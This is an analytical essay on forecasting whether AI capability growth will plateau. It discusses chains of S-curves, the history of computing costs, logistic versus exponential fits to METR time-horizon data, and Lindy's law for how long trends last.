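Both restarts therefore needed more computing power, which helped the neglected method much more than the leading one. Measuring how much Gaussian mixtures or phrase tables improved with more data and computing power would have revealed little about how much neural networks could improve with them.

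### How flat the plateaus were

Speech recognition had a real plateau on telephone conversations, but the field kept progressing. The lowest error rate on broadcast news was 27% in a 1995 pilot test. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that it had fallen from 16.2% to 13.5% within a year. When systems became good at one task, NIST introduced a harder one, and the headline error rate rose again. A chart that joined the hardest tests of each period would show little progress even while error rates on every task were falling.

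Machine translation hardly plateaued in the years before deep learning. Phrase-based systems were only about a decade old and still improving slowly when neural networks overtook them. Translation is therefore a better example of one method replacing another than of progress resuming after a long stall.

People also remember these cases because progress in them restarted. Rule-based translation received the same enormous increase in computing power after 1966 but never regained its lead, and Gaussian mixtures did not regain theirs in speech recognition after 2012. In 2005, neural networks looked like another method that had lost. The two restarts show that growing inputs can revive an old approach, but not how often that happens.

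## Long exponentials as chains of S-curves

Progress in speech recognition had flattened before neural networks replaced Gaussian mixtures and started a new S-curve. Some forecasters think all long exponential trends work this way. Each paradigm follows its own S-curve, and a new paradigm takes over at about the time the old one flattens. The best performance available at each date then traces a longer curve, called the envelope, which keeps rising after each paradigm has stalled. If these forecasters are right, a plateau in one method of AI scaling would be little reason to expect a plateau in AI overall.

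### Envelope curves and paradigms

The envelope became a forecasting tool in the 1960s. The physicist Robert Ayres championed it, and Jantsch (1967) covered it in *Technological forecasting in perspective*, a survey of many forecasting techniques for the OECD. A forecaster plots the best performance of each generation of a technology on a logarithmic scale, draws a smooth curve along the tops, and extends it without knowing what the next generation will be. The physicist Stanley Livingston had already drawn a well-known chart of this kind for particle accelerators.

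The method suited people who distrusted specialists. Deep Plum's *Conservatives* reproduces a 1967 passage in which the engineer Francis Clauser complained that engineers find their immediate problems so formidable that they imagine "a natural barrier ahead" and expect progress to flatten.

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi offered a theory of the individual curves, adapting the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. For Dosi, a technological paradigm is a shared model of a technology, such as the microprocessor, together with the problems engineers consider worth solving, such as making its parts smaller. He also observed that a paradigm blinds engineers to alternatives, so his theory explains steady progress within a paradigm better than it explains the arrival of a successor.

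The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the boldest version of this idea around 2000. He plotted how much computing $1,000 bought over the twentieth century and counted five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected a sixth to take over once chip makers could no longer shrink transistors. He also thought growth was speeding up, from a doubling every three years before 1950 to one every year by 2001.

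### Adding three curves

A small example shows what the claim requires. Take three logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, inflection points in years 10, 20 and 30, and an initial growth rate k of 0.5 a year. Their sum is

y = 10/(1 + exp(−0.5(t − 10))) + 100/(1 + exp(−0.5(t − 20))) + 1,000/(1 + exp(−0.5(t − 30)))

In year 20, the first curve contributes 9.9, the second 50 and the third 6.7, for a total of 66.6. In the last column of the table, the third curve comes fifteen years later, so its inflection point falls in year 45.

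| Year | Total, third curve on time | Total, third curve 15 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 17.4 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 66.6 | 59.9 |
| 25 | 178 | 102 |
| 30 | 609 | 110 |
| 35 | 1,034 | 117 |
| 40 | 1,103 | 186 |
| 45 | 1,109 | 610 |

When the third curve arrives on time, the total rises about 12-fold between years 10 and 20 and about 9-fold between years 20 and 30, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. When it arrives late, the total rises only 14% between years 25 and 35, then fivefold in the next decade. Growth stops after year 35 in the on-time column because the example has no fourth curve.

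If successors keep coming, the long-run growth rate is

g = ln(r) / D

where r is the ratio of each ceiling to the one before, and D is the number of years between inflection points. Here g is ln(10)/10, or 0.23, which is 26% a year. The growth rate of the individual curves, k, doesn't appear in the formula and affects only how smooth the total is. With k = 1, the total would double between years 10 and 15 and then rise nearly sixfold by year 20.

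The exponential therefore comes entirely from assuming that a successor arrives every ten years and is ten times as good. S-curves don't explain why successors would arrive at such regular intervals.

### Two centuries of computing costs

Computing is the best-documented chain of S-curves. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compiles data on 253 devices and divides the history of computing into seven stages: manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. After inflation, the cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

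To compare such different machines, Nordhaus had to link several measures of speed, from adding columns of numbers to running modern test programs. He checked the resulting index by having a personal computer do simple additions and multiplications. The computer's measured advantage over manual arithmetic was within about 15% of what the index implied.

The halving times below follow from his estimates of how fast the cost fell.

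| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

The cost of computing kept falling quickly for sixty years while engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and then with microprocessors, which is good evidence that a long exponential can outlast the technologies that make it up. The earlier stages fit the theory less well. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators replaced manual arithmetic without starting an exponential, and the median cost of computing fell only fivefold between manual calculation and the machines of 1900–1939. In 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat an expert US Army operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests. Nordhaus warns that his figures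 before 1945 may contain large errors, but he finds a sharp break around 1944. Kurzweil's estimate of a doubling every three years before 1950 averages decades of slow progress with the first few years of electronic computers.

The microprocessor stage is awkward for the opposite reason. Costs fell about four-million-fold between the median machine of the 1970s and that of 2000–2006. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the improvement since manual calculation, and nearly all of it came within a single stage that showed no sign of levelling off. Nordhaus could not explain why progress was slowest in the decade after Intel introduced the first microprocessor in 1971, but the slowdown shows that a new paradigm doesn't always bring faster progress at once.

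### Which paradigms, and which envelopes

Defenders of the theory can reply that microprocessors were also a chain of S-curves. Chip makers changed the type of transistor, the metal in the wiring and later the transistor's shape, much as disk-drive makers kept replacing components. This is true, but if analysts can divide any smooth trend into smaller paradigms afterwards, no trend can contradict the theory. They can explain continued growth by saying that a successor arrived unnoticed, or a halt by saying that the successor is late.

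The recognised paradigms also differ too much in length to help forecast when the next one will start. In Nordhaus's list, relays lasted five years and mechanical calculators more than three centuries.

The best-known envelopes also became well known because they continued. A Government of Canada paper (1974) gave transport speeds, from jets to supersonic aircraft, and computer memory capacity as examples of successions that forecasters could project. Memory capacity grew enormously in the following decades, while supersonic airliners failed. Anyone who learned about envelopes only from computing would miss the failure. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO, Hetman warned that projections assume past conditions will continue practically unchanged.

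In *Turning Point*, a later paper about the end of exponential economic growth, Ayres (2006) cites his own defence of envelope curves as the strongest argument for further growth. The argument is that the economy has a lot of inertia. This is a reasonable starting point, but it gives no estimate of how long the growth will last.

### Successors that came late

Processors had a successor technology ready at one power limit but not at the next. By the early 1990s, the bipolar transistors in IBM's mainframes produced so much heat that making them faster had become impractical. IBM switched to CMOS, a cooler-running technology that other computer makers had used in cheaper machines for years. When CMOS reached its own power limit around 2004, no comparable replacement was ready, and none has appeared since.

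Particle accelerators, an early example of envelope curves, also stalled. The Tevatron, near Chicago, accelerated protons to about 900 billion electronvolts in 1987 and to only 980 billion after an upgrade in 2001. American physicists had designed, and knew how to build, a machine that would have reached 20 trillion, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 as costs rose. So the record hardly moved until Europe's Large Hadron Collider passed the Tevatron in late 2009.

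Electric cars had to wait much longer for a good enough battery. They were still competing with petrol and steam cars around 1905, but their batteries gave them too little range. Eighty years later, Ayres (1987) still called the range inadequate in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*. Lithium-ion batteries came to market in 1991 and took about two more decades to become good and cheap enough for ordinary cars.

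Some expected successors have not arrived, and no fusion plant yet supplies commercial electricity. Most physicists assumed that fusion reactors would not be much harder to build than fission reactors, because the hydrogen bomb had followed so soon after the atomic bomb. But they then discovered instabilities in the hot gas that made it extremely difficult to contain. Ayres wrote that the expected date of a practical fusion plant slipped further into the future each year.

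### Why successors often turn up

A plateau raises the reward for finding a successor. Ayres cites the economist Gerhard Mensch, who argued that companies in growing markets invest in making more of the same product. Once those markets are saturated, new technologies accumulating "on the shelf" become the best investment. Mensch's theory implies that major innovations cluster in depressions. Ayres thought some clustering had occurred, but that its cause was unclear.

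Foster's figures for tyre cords, which Ayres reproduces, show how large the difference in returns can be. The first $60 million spent on rayon cord raised its performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25%, and the last $25 million by 5%. By then nylon was better than rayon, and polyester was improving rapidly. A forecaster who looked only at rayon would have seen a ceiling and missed both successors.

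A successor may also come from people working on a different problem. Bell Laboratories began the work that led to the transistor because telephone relays were on course to use huge amounts of electricity by the 1960s. It had working transistors by 1948, before most people realised that unreliable vacuum tubes would hold back computers.

These cases are a good reason not to treat the ceiling of one paradigm as the ceiling of a whole field. They give less reason to expect a successor on time, because its arrival depends on when work on it began and how hard the remaining problems are. Each successor can also cost more to develop than the last. Petrol refiners spent $92,000 developing the first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, introduced in 1913, and about $15 million on the process they introduced in 1942. Fusion shows that even an enormous potential reward may not be enough to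 produce a successor on time.

### The sequence in AI since 2020

Since 2020, AI developers have added new methods often enough that AI progress looks like a chain of S-curves. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, showed what larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, could achieve. In 2022 OpenAI applied instruction and preference training, which uses people's example answers and their rankings of a model's outputs to make the model more helpful. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

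OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, introduced many users to reinforcement learning for reasoning. o1 learned to reason at length by being rewarded for correct answers, and it improved further when it used more compute to answer. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Developers have since built agents, which use such models to carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers and code editors.

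Epoch AI's index can help show whether reasoning models continued the old trend or steepened it. A successor that arrives on time, as in the three-curve example, leaves the long-run slope unchanged. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year from then until late 2025. If that date is right, o1 can't have started the acceleration, because it came out five months later. But the estimated date relies on a small number of record-setting models and could easily be off by several months.

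The acceleration showed up mainly in programming and mathematics and not on WeirdML, so reasoning models probably steepened the trend for work that a computer can check and may only have continued it for other work. It is unclear whether they took over from a method that was nearly exhausted. The slow fall in OpenAI's pretraining error before 2026 fits that explanation, but the much faster fall since then does not.

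### One paradigm or several

People disagree about whether these methods are separate paradigms. The argument for a single paradigm is that all of these models are large neural networks, nearly always Transformers, that first learn to predict text and improve with more compute. Reinforcement learning also depends on what a model has already learned. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that models without reasoning training could solve at least as many problems as the trained versions if both had enough attempts, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But a team at Nvidia reported later that year that longer reinforcement learning could enable a model to solve problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had.

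The main argument for treating these methods as separate paradigms is that each needs a different input. Pretraining needs text, preference training needs human judgements, and reinforcement learning for reasoning needs problems with answers that a computer can check. Developers could run short of one input while the others remained plentiful. Treating the methods separately also fits Dosi's definition, since each gives engineers different problems to work on. Ge, Bastani and Bastani also use separate curves for base and reasoning abilities in their model of AI progress.

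If there have been five AI paradigms since 2020, the field has an excellent record of finding successors on time, but if there has been only one, no paradigm has been replaced in that period, and the record is no evidence that a replacement will be ready if AI scaling as a whole stalls.

The three-curve example isn't a perfect model of either view, because AI developers have mostly combined these methods. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but an agent still relies on pretraining, preference training and reasoning training. Its capability may be closer to the product of their contributions than to the sum. In that case, if better pretraining improves a system by 10% a year and better reasoning training by 30%, together they improve it by 43%. If pretraining stalls, annual improvement falls to 30% and stays there until another method improves faster. If the contributions were added instead,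 the stalled method's share of the total would soon be too small to matter.

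## Telling the middle of an S-curve from its end

If AI developers combine several methods, future progress depends on how close each method is to its ceiling. The trendline is poor evidence of that, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling L is nearly identical to the exponential L · exp(k(t − t0)). To see how slowly the two separate, suppose the curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, so that y = pL. Rearranging the formula gives exp(k(t − t0)) = p/(1 − p). The exponential has then reached pL/(1 − p), and dividing one by the other gives

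logistic / exponential = 1 − p

The logistic curve is therefore a fraction p below the exponential. Its proportional growth rate, k(1 − p), has fallen by the same fraction.

A gap of 30% or 50% can be hard to notice, because the forecaster doesn't know k and has to estimate it from the same data, and an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate follows the bending curve quite closely. The fourth column of the table gives the largest difference between the best-fitting exponential (on a logarithmic scale) and any of five observations. It assumes the observations are perfectly accurate and equally spaced, starting when the curve was at 1% of its ceiling.

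| Share of ceiling reached (p) | Gap below the original exponential | Growth rate, compared with the start | Largest miss of the best-fitting exponential | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 10-fold |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 7% | 3.3-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 14% | 2-fold |

So even at the inflection point, when the quantity can only double once more, an exponential passes within about 14% of every observation. Measurements of AI are much less accurate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The typical error is therefore nearly a factor of two, about as large as the whole gap at the inflection point. Errors only partly average out over several models, because METR tests the models on many of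 the same tasks.

A logistic curve becomes easier to tell from an exponential as more data comes in. One early doubling time after the inflection point, the logistic is at a third of the exponential it first followed and has only 50% left to grow. After two, it is at a fifth and has only 25% left to grow, so a forecast is no longer much use by the time the difference is clear.

In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to study errors in the fitted ceilings. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling has an error of less than 20%, with 90% confidence. A forecaster can rely on this rule only after establishing that the data cover half of the range, which is usually the point in dispute. The rule also assumes that the trend is logistic. The logistic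 curves that matched world oil production so well were fitted to plenty of data and still gave ceilings that were far too low.

### Early and late calls

The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts are the best-known case of expecting growth to level off too soon. According to The Economist in 2024, the agency predicted in 2009 that global solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016 and reached 1,419 in 2023. The forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, but the actual rate up to 2023 was about 34%.

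A chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, shows that later editions of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeated the mistake. Most editions showed annual additions of solar capacity staying near their latest level. Constant additions make total capacity a straight line, and a logistic curve is almost straight around its inflection point. In effect, the agency kept placing the inflection point in the present. The agency presents these figures as scenarios based on particular policies, and governments later did more for solar power than the 2009 scenario assumed, but this defence gets weaker with each edition that repeats the mistake.

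The United Nations made a similar error about falling birth rates. In 2019 it projected that South Korean fertility would level off at about 1.1 children per woman in the early 2020s. The rate instead fell to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024. The Financial Times pointed out in 2025 that the UN had expected about 350,000 South Korean births in 2023, but there were 230,000.

Nuclear power shows the opposite error. In 1974, after years of rapid growth, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The world had about 350, so even the low end of the forecast was ten times too high. Neither always extrapolating growth nor always expecting it to level off would have worked for both solar and nuclear power. Costs would have been a better guide. Solar panels kept getting cheaper as factories made more of them,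 while American reactors were already getting more expensive to build in the early 1970s.

### A logistic curve for METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They used the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential to such data with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), and had reported that a logistic curve put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own logistic curve, which put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

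The two teams disagree largely because they measured errors differently. Both used least squares, which chooses the curve with the smallest total of squared errors, but METR measured errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues measured them in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives 4 minutes for an early model whose horizon was really 8, and 160 minutes for a late model whose horizon was really 200. On the raw scale the errors are 4 and 40 minutes, so after squaring, the late model counts a hundred times as much. On the logarithmic scale the curve is off by a factor of 2 for the early model and 1.25 for the late one, so after squaring the logarithms of those factors, the early model counts nearly ten times as much.

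A fit to the raw time horizons therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Over a period as short as the 14 months from OpenAI's o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many curves look nearly straight. A logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point, so it isn't surprising that the fitted inflection point fell in the middle of those months. Fitting the logarithms of the time horizons suits this data better, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its size. But it gives GPT-2, which could manage only tasks of a few seconds, as much weight as the latest model.

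Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But they chose the logistic curve to minimise this error, and METR did not choose its exponential that way. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter and can match an exponential arbitrarily closely if its inflection point is far enough in the future, so it can't do worse when both are fitted the same way.

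Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a more flexible exponential that includes curves like METR's as a limiting case, so it could have come very close to METR's error of 340. Its error was 2,875, presumably because they fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks rather than to the horizons.

### Base models and reasoning

Their second model separates the abilities of the underlying language model from the gains due to reasoning:

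h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is base capability, r is reasoning capability (zero for models without reasoning training), and γ1 and γ2 are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. Because the equation multiplies the two parts, growth in reasoning can keep h rising after base capability has levelled off.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which capability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth is exponential at first, slows at each inflection point, and stops after the last. Because growth never speeds up, the simplified version can't describe an acceleration like the one in Epoch AI's index in 2024. The fitted version can, because its reasoning term starts from zero.

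The fitted model put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The second date was more than six months after the last data point and rested on at most seven reasoning models. By this fit, reasoning was still below half its ceiling, where the curve is hardest to tell from an exponential. The paper also suggests that base capability levelled off because scaling had become too expensive. OpenAI's error figures began falling much faster in early 2026, which makes it doubtful that cost is a lasting limit.

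### The models that came next

The simple logistic curve failed almost at once. METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and just under two hours for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A logistic curve with its midpoint between those two models has a ceiling of very roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that it evaluated in March.

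METR had meanwhile expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by more than half, so estimates from before and after the expansion are not quite comparable. But the change is far too small to explain the curve's error.

Astral Codex Ten lists Ge and colleagues first among plateaus called too early. That is fair to the paper's simple logistic curve but not to the rest of the paper, which explicitly presents its models as an alternative worth considering, not a rigorous forecast. The two-part curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the AI models of that spring couldn't distinguish between them. Both curves predicted time horizons that were too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2.7 hours, a doubling every seven months gives about 3.5 hours in early February and about 4 at the end of March.

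People who expected fast progress underestimated it too. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative. She still didn't take the estimate of 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks, METR more often guesses how long those take humans, and the best models had nearly mastered the whole set.

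This has made the two-part model hard to test. It predicts a slowdown after June 2026, but METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had that spring. A model that has passed nearly every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100. If the measured horizon stopped rising, nobody could tell whether the models or the tasks had reached their limit. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

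That update, which found some capabilities still growing exponentially, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people on one of the open-ended tasks, scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's index shows no sign of a slowdown either. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. This counts against the idea that reasoning was about to level off, but not decisively. Progress just past its inflection point would still be growing at nearly half its original rate, and other methods may have made up for any slowdown in reasoning.

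Whether the pace of progress appears to have changed can depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development), Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that reading is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Outsiders who wait for public releases may therefore be late to notice a speedup or a slowdown.

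### Is an hour always an hour?

The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to measure it. METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Their simpler model is

log(q / (1 − q)) = α − β · f(log2 t)

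where q is the chance that an AI completes a task that takes a person time t, α is the AI's ability and β is a constant. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, subject only to the rule that longer tasks can't be easier on average.

They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks of 5 minutes and 25 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check this, they repeatedly fitted the model to about four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The model beat a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, and most of the gain in accuracy came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

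They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted ability, α, without converting it into minutes, the trend was almost identical to METR's published one, with an R² of 0.996. METR's line therefore seems to be a good record of how ability has grown, even though some of its horizons are wrong when expressed in minutes.

The more worrying possibility for anyone looking for a plateau is that f does not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the current set, which go up to about 30 hours. If f is steep between one day and one week, the time horizon will appear to stall while ability keeps growing at the same rate. If it is flat there, a small improvement in ability will raise the horizon sharply. In the first case, a logistic curve fitted to the horizons would indicate an approaching ceiling.

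Nguyen and Fithian also found that when METR ran the same model on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases. Repeated runs therefore add less information than independent runs would, and treating them as independent understates the uncertainty in the results.

### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

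In November 2026, Naam supported his criticism of benchmarks by converting models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style horizons and comparing them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. When he used the best model of 1 September instead, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that AI systems at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, and those at Google only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

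The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting one scale into another, not from a measurement by METR, and it lies in the range where METR considers its own estimates unreliable. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's models with estimates for the same models.

OpenAI's published success rates, estimated separately for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table come from a logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

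| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months, and its October value is close to Naam's figure of about 12 minutes. This fits his claim that real progress at high reliability is far slower than the forecasts. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling every five months, about as fast as METR's trend. Whether progress looks close to a plateau therefore depends on the success rate. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table.

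On OpenAI's tasks, success also depends much less on length than it does on METR's. Success varies widely between types of work, so an agent that fails a two-hour task at OpenAI may fail because it does that type of work badly. If length isn't the main obstacle, converting success rates into hours loses much of the information in them.

Naam's critics also object that some tasks may be impossible, which matters most at high success rates. If 15% of tasks can't be done as stated, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR at least checks that people can complete most of its tasks.

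Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its agents' improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may learn to give agents the jobs that agents do well, which raises the success rate, or they may give harder jobs to better agents, which lowers it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its newest model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that humans remain involved even though AI is automating some parts of the work. That supports Naam's view of how far AI is from replacing researchers. It is little evidence for or against a plateau, because a system can be well short of that goal and still be improving quickly. Naam has shown convincingly that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job a company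 can hand over to AI. His evidence that growth is slow covers a few months and depends heavily on the 80% threshold.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the curve

Rising cost per unit of improvement is usually a better warning than a bend in the trend, because an organisation can hide exhaustion for years by spending more, as drug companies did. Counting the effort is difficult for AI. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more compute for their experiments, which would cut AI's share to less than half. He uses a model in which

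software progress ∝ labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. On this formula, a 1.9-fold speed-up takes 3.2 times as much labour if compute for experiments stays the same, but only 1.9 times as much of each if both grow together. In neither case have ideas become easier to find. The speed-up is good evidence against a plateau at Anthropic now, but it would fade if the company could no longer increase those inputs.

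The figures from OpenAI are more ambiguous. Its researchers used 11 times as much agent time in October as in May, according to Infobae, while its version of Epoch AI's index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's own trend. If agent time counts as research effort, the gain per unit of effort has dropped sharply. But much of that time may go to low-value work, and research done in October will mostly show up in later models. A better test is whether the index speeds up in 2027.

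Distance from a limit helps locate a technology on its S-curve if someone has measured the limit separately from the trend. Chip designers in 2004 had such a measurement for the limit of air cooling. AI researchers have none for prediction error, because they estimate the floor E in the scaling formula from the same curve they want to extend. If the floor is 0.65, OpenAI's reduction in error from 0.99 to 0.76 is about two thirds of what is possible, but if the floor is 0.40, it is only about two fifths.

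When neither effort nor limits are known, the state of rival approaches can help tell the middle of a curve from its end. As with disk drives, a stall is stronger evidence of the end if competitors share it. The evidence from rival AI developers currently conflicts, since Google reports no significant acceleration while METR finds a large one at Anthropic. Small tests of unfashionable methods are also worth watching, because they gave the first sign of the restart in speech recognition. Such tests can show that the leading method has a possible successor, though not that a plateau will end soon.

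## How long technology trends usually last

A forecaster who can't tell from a trend how close it is to ending can still look at how long similar trends lasted. In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger marked where progress stopped and resumed in 11 long records of performance. He counted 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years (20 on average), and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years (21 on average).

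The land speed record rose from 1898 to 1909, from 1921 to 1939 and from 1963 to 1970. The plateaus in between lasted 12 and 24 years, and another of 27 years followed. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors improved from 1920 to 1940, then stayed flat through 1970, when the data end. Lasers made the most intense artificial light ten billion times as intense in the 16 years after 1960, but the maximum intensity then did not increase for 19 years.

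Heninger identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. He also counted as plateaus two periods when particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly. The sample isn't random. The records come from Sahal's 1981 book and an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology, and a search for jumps tends to find records with flat stretches before them. Several plateaus fall in the Second World War, when research priorities changed. Some plateaus and periods of progress were continuing when the data ended, so the true averages are probably longer.

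### Lindy's law and the Berlin Wall

Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten offers Lindy's law as a rule for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. The law is the expectation that something will continue for about as long as it already has. Alexander imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

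In the simplest form of the law, a trend that has lasted a years will last at least t more with probability

a / (a + t)

Alexander dates AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old. That gives it a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, so a 22% chance of ending sooner, and a 50% chance of ending within seven years.

He describes this as a trend continuing for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under this formula. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long lifespans. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives the version in which the mean remaining life is proportional to age. If the mean remaining life equals age, the probability that a trend of age a lasts another t years becomes (a/(a + t))², and the chance that AI scaling ends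 within two years rises from 22% to 40%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached the simple formula by another route. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the date of his visit. He therefore had a 50% chance of having come during the middle half of the wall's existence. In that case, between one quarter and three quarters of its life lay ahead, so it would stand for another two years and eight months to 24 years. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

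Let x be the share of a trend's total life that has already passed. A trend of age a will last at least t more years if x is at most a/(a + t). If x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probability that the trend lasts that long is also a/(a + t).

Gott (1993) preferred a range that should be right 95% of the time, in which the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For AI scaling, that means between about two months and 273 years. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that the range had a 94.55% success rate for the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, with one case still undecided.

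### What the rule leaves out

The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, pointed out that Gott's rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves (2008) explained the mistake in a sequel with the same title. In a large group of people chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives, which explains Gott's success with world leaders. But it doesn't follow that a particular person of known age has an even chance of living to twice that age.

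Once the age is known, the right calculation uses the lifespans of comparable cases and leaves out those that ended earlier:

chance of lasting t more years = S(a + t) / S(a)

where S(x) is the share of cases that last at least x years. This equals a/(a + t) only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, which describes something with no typical lifespan at all.

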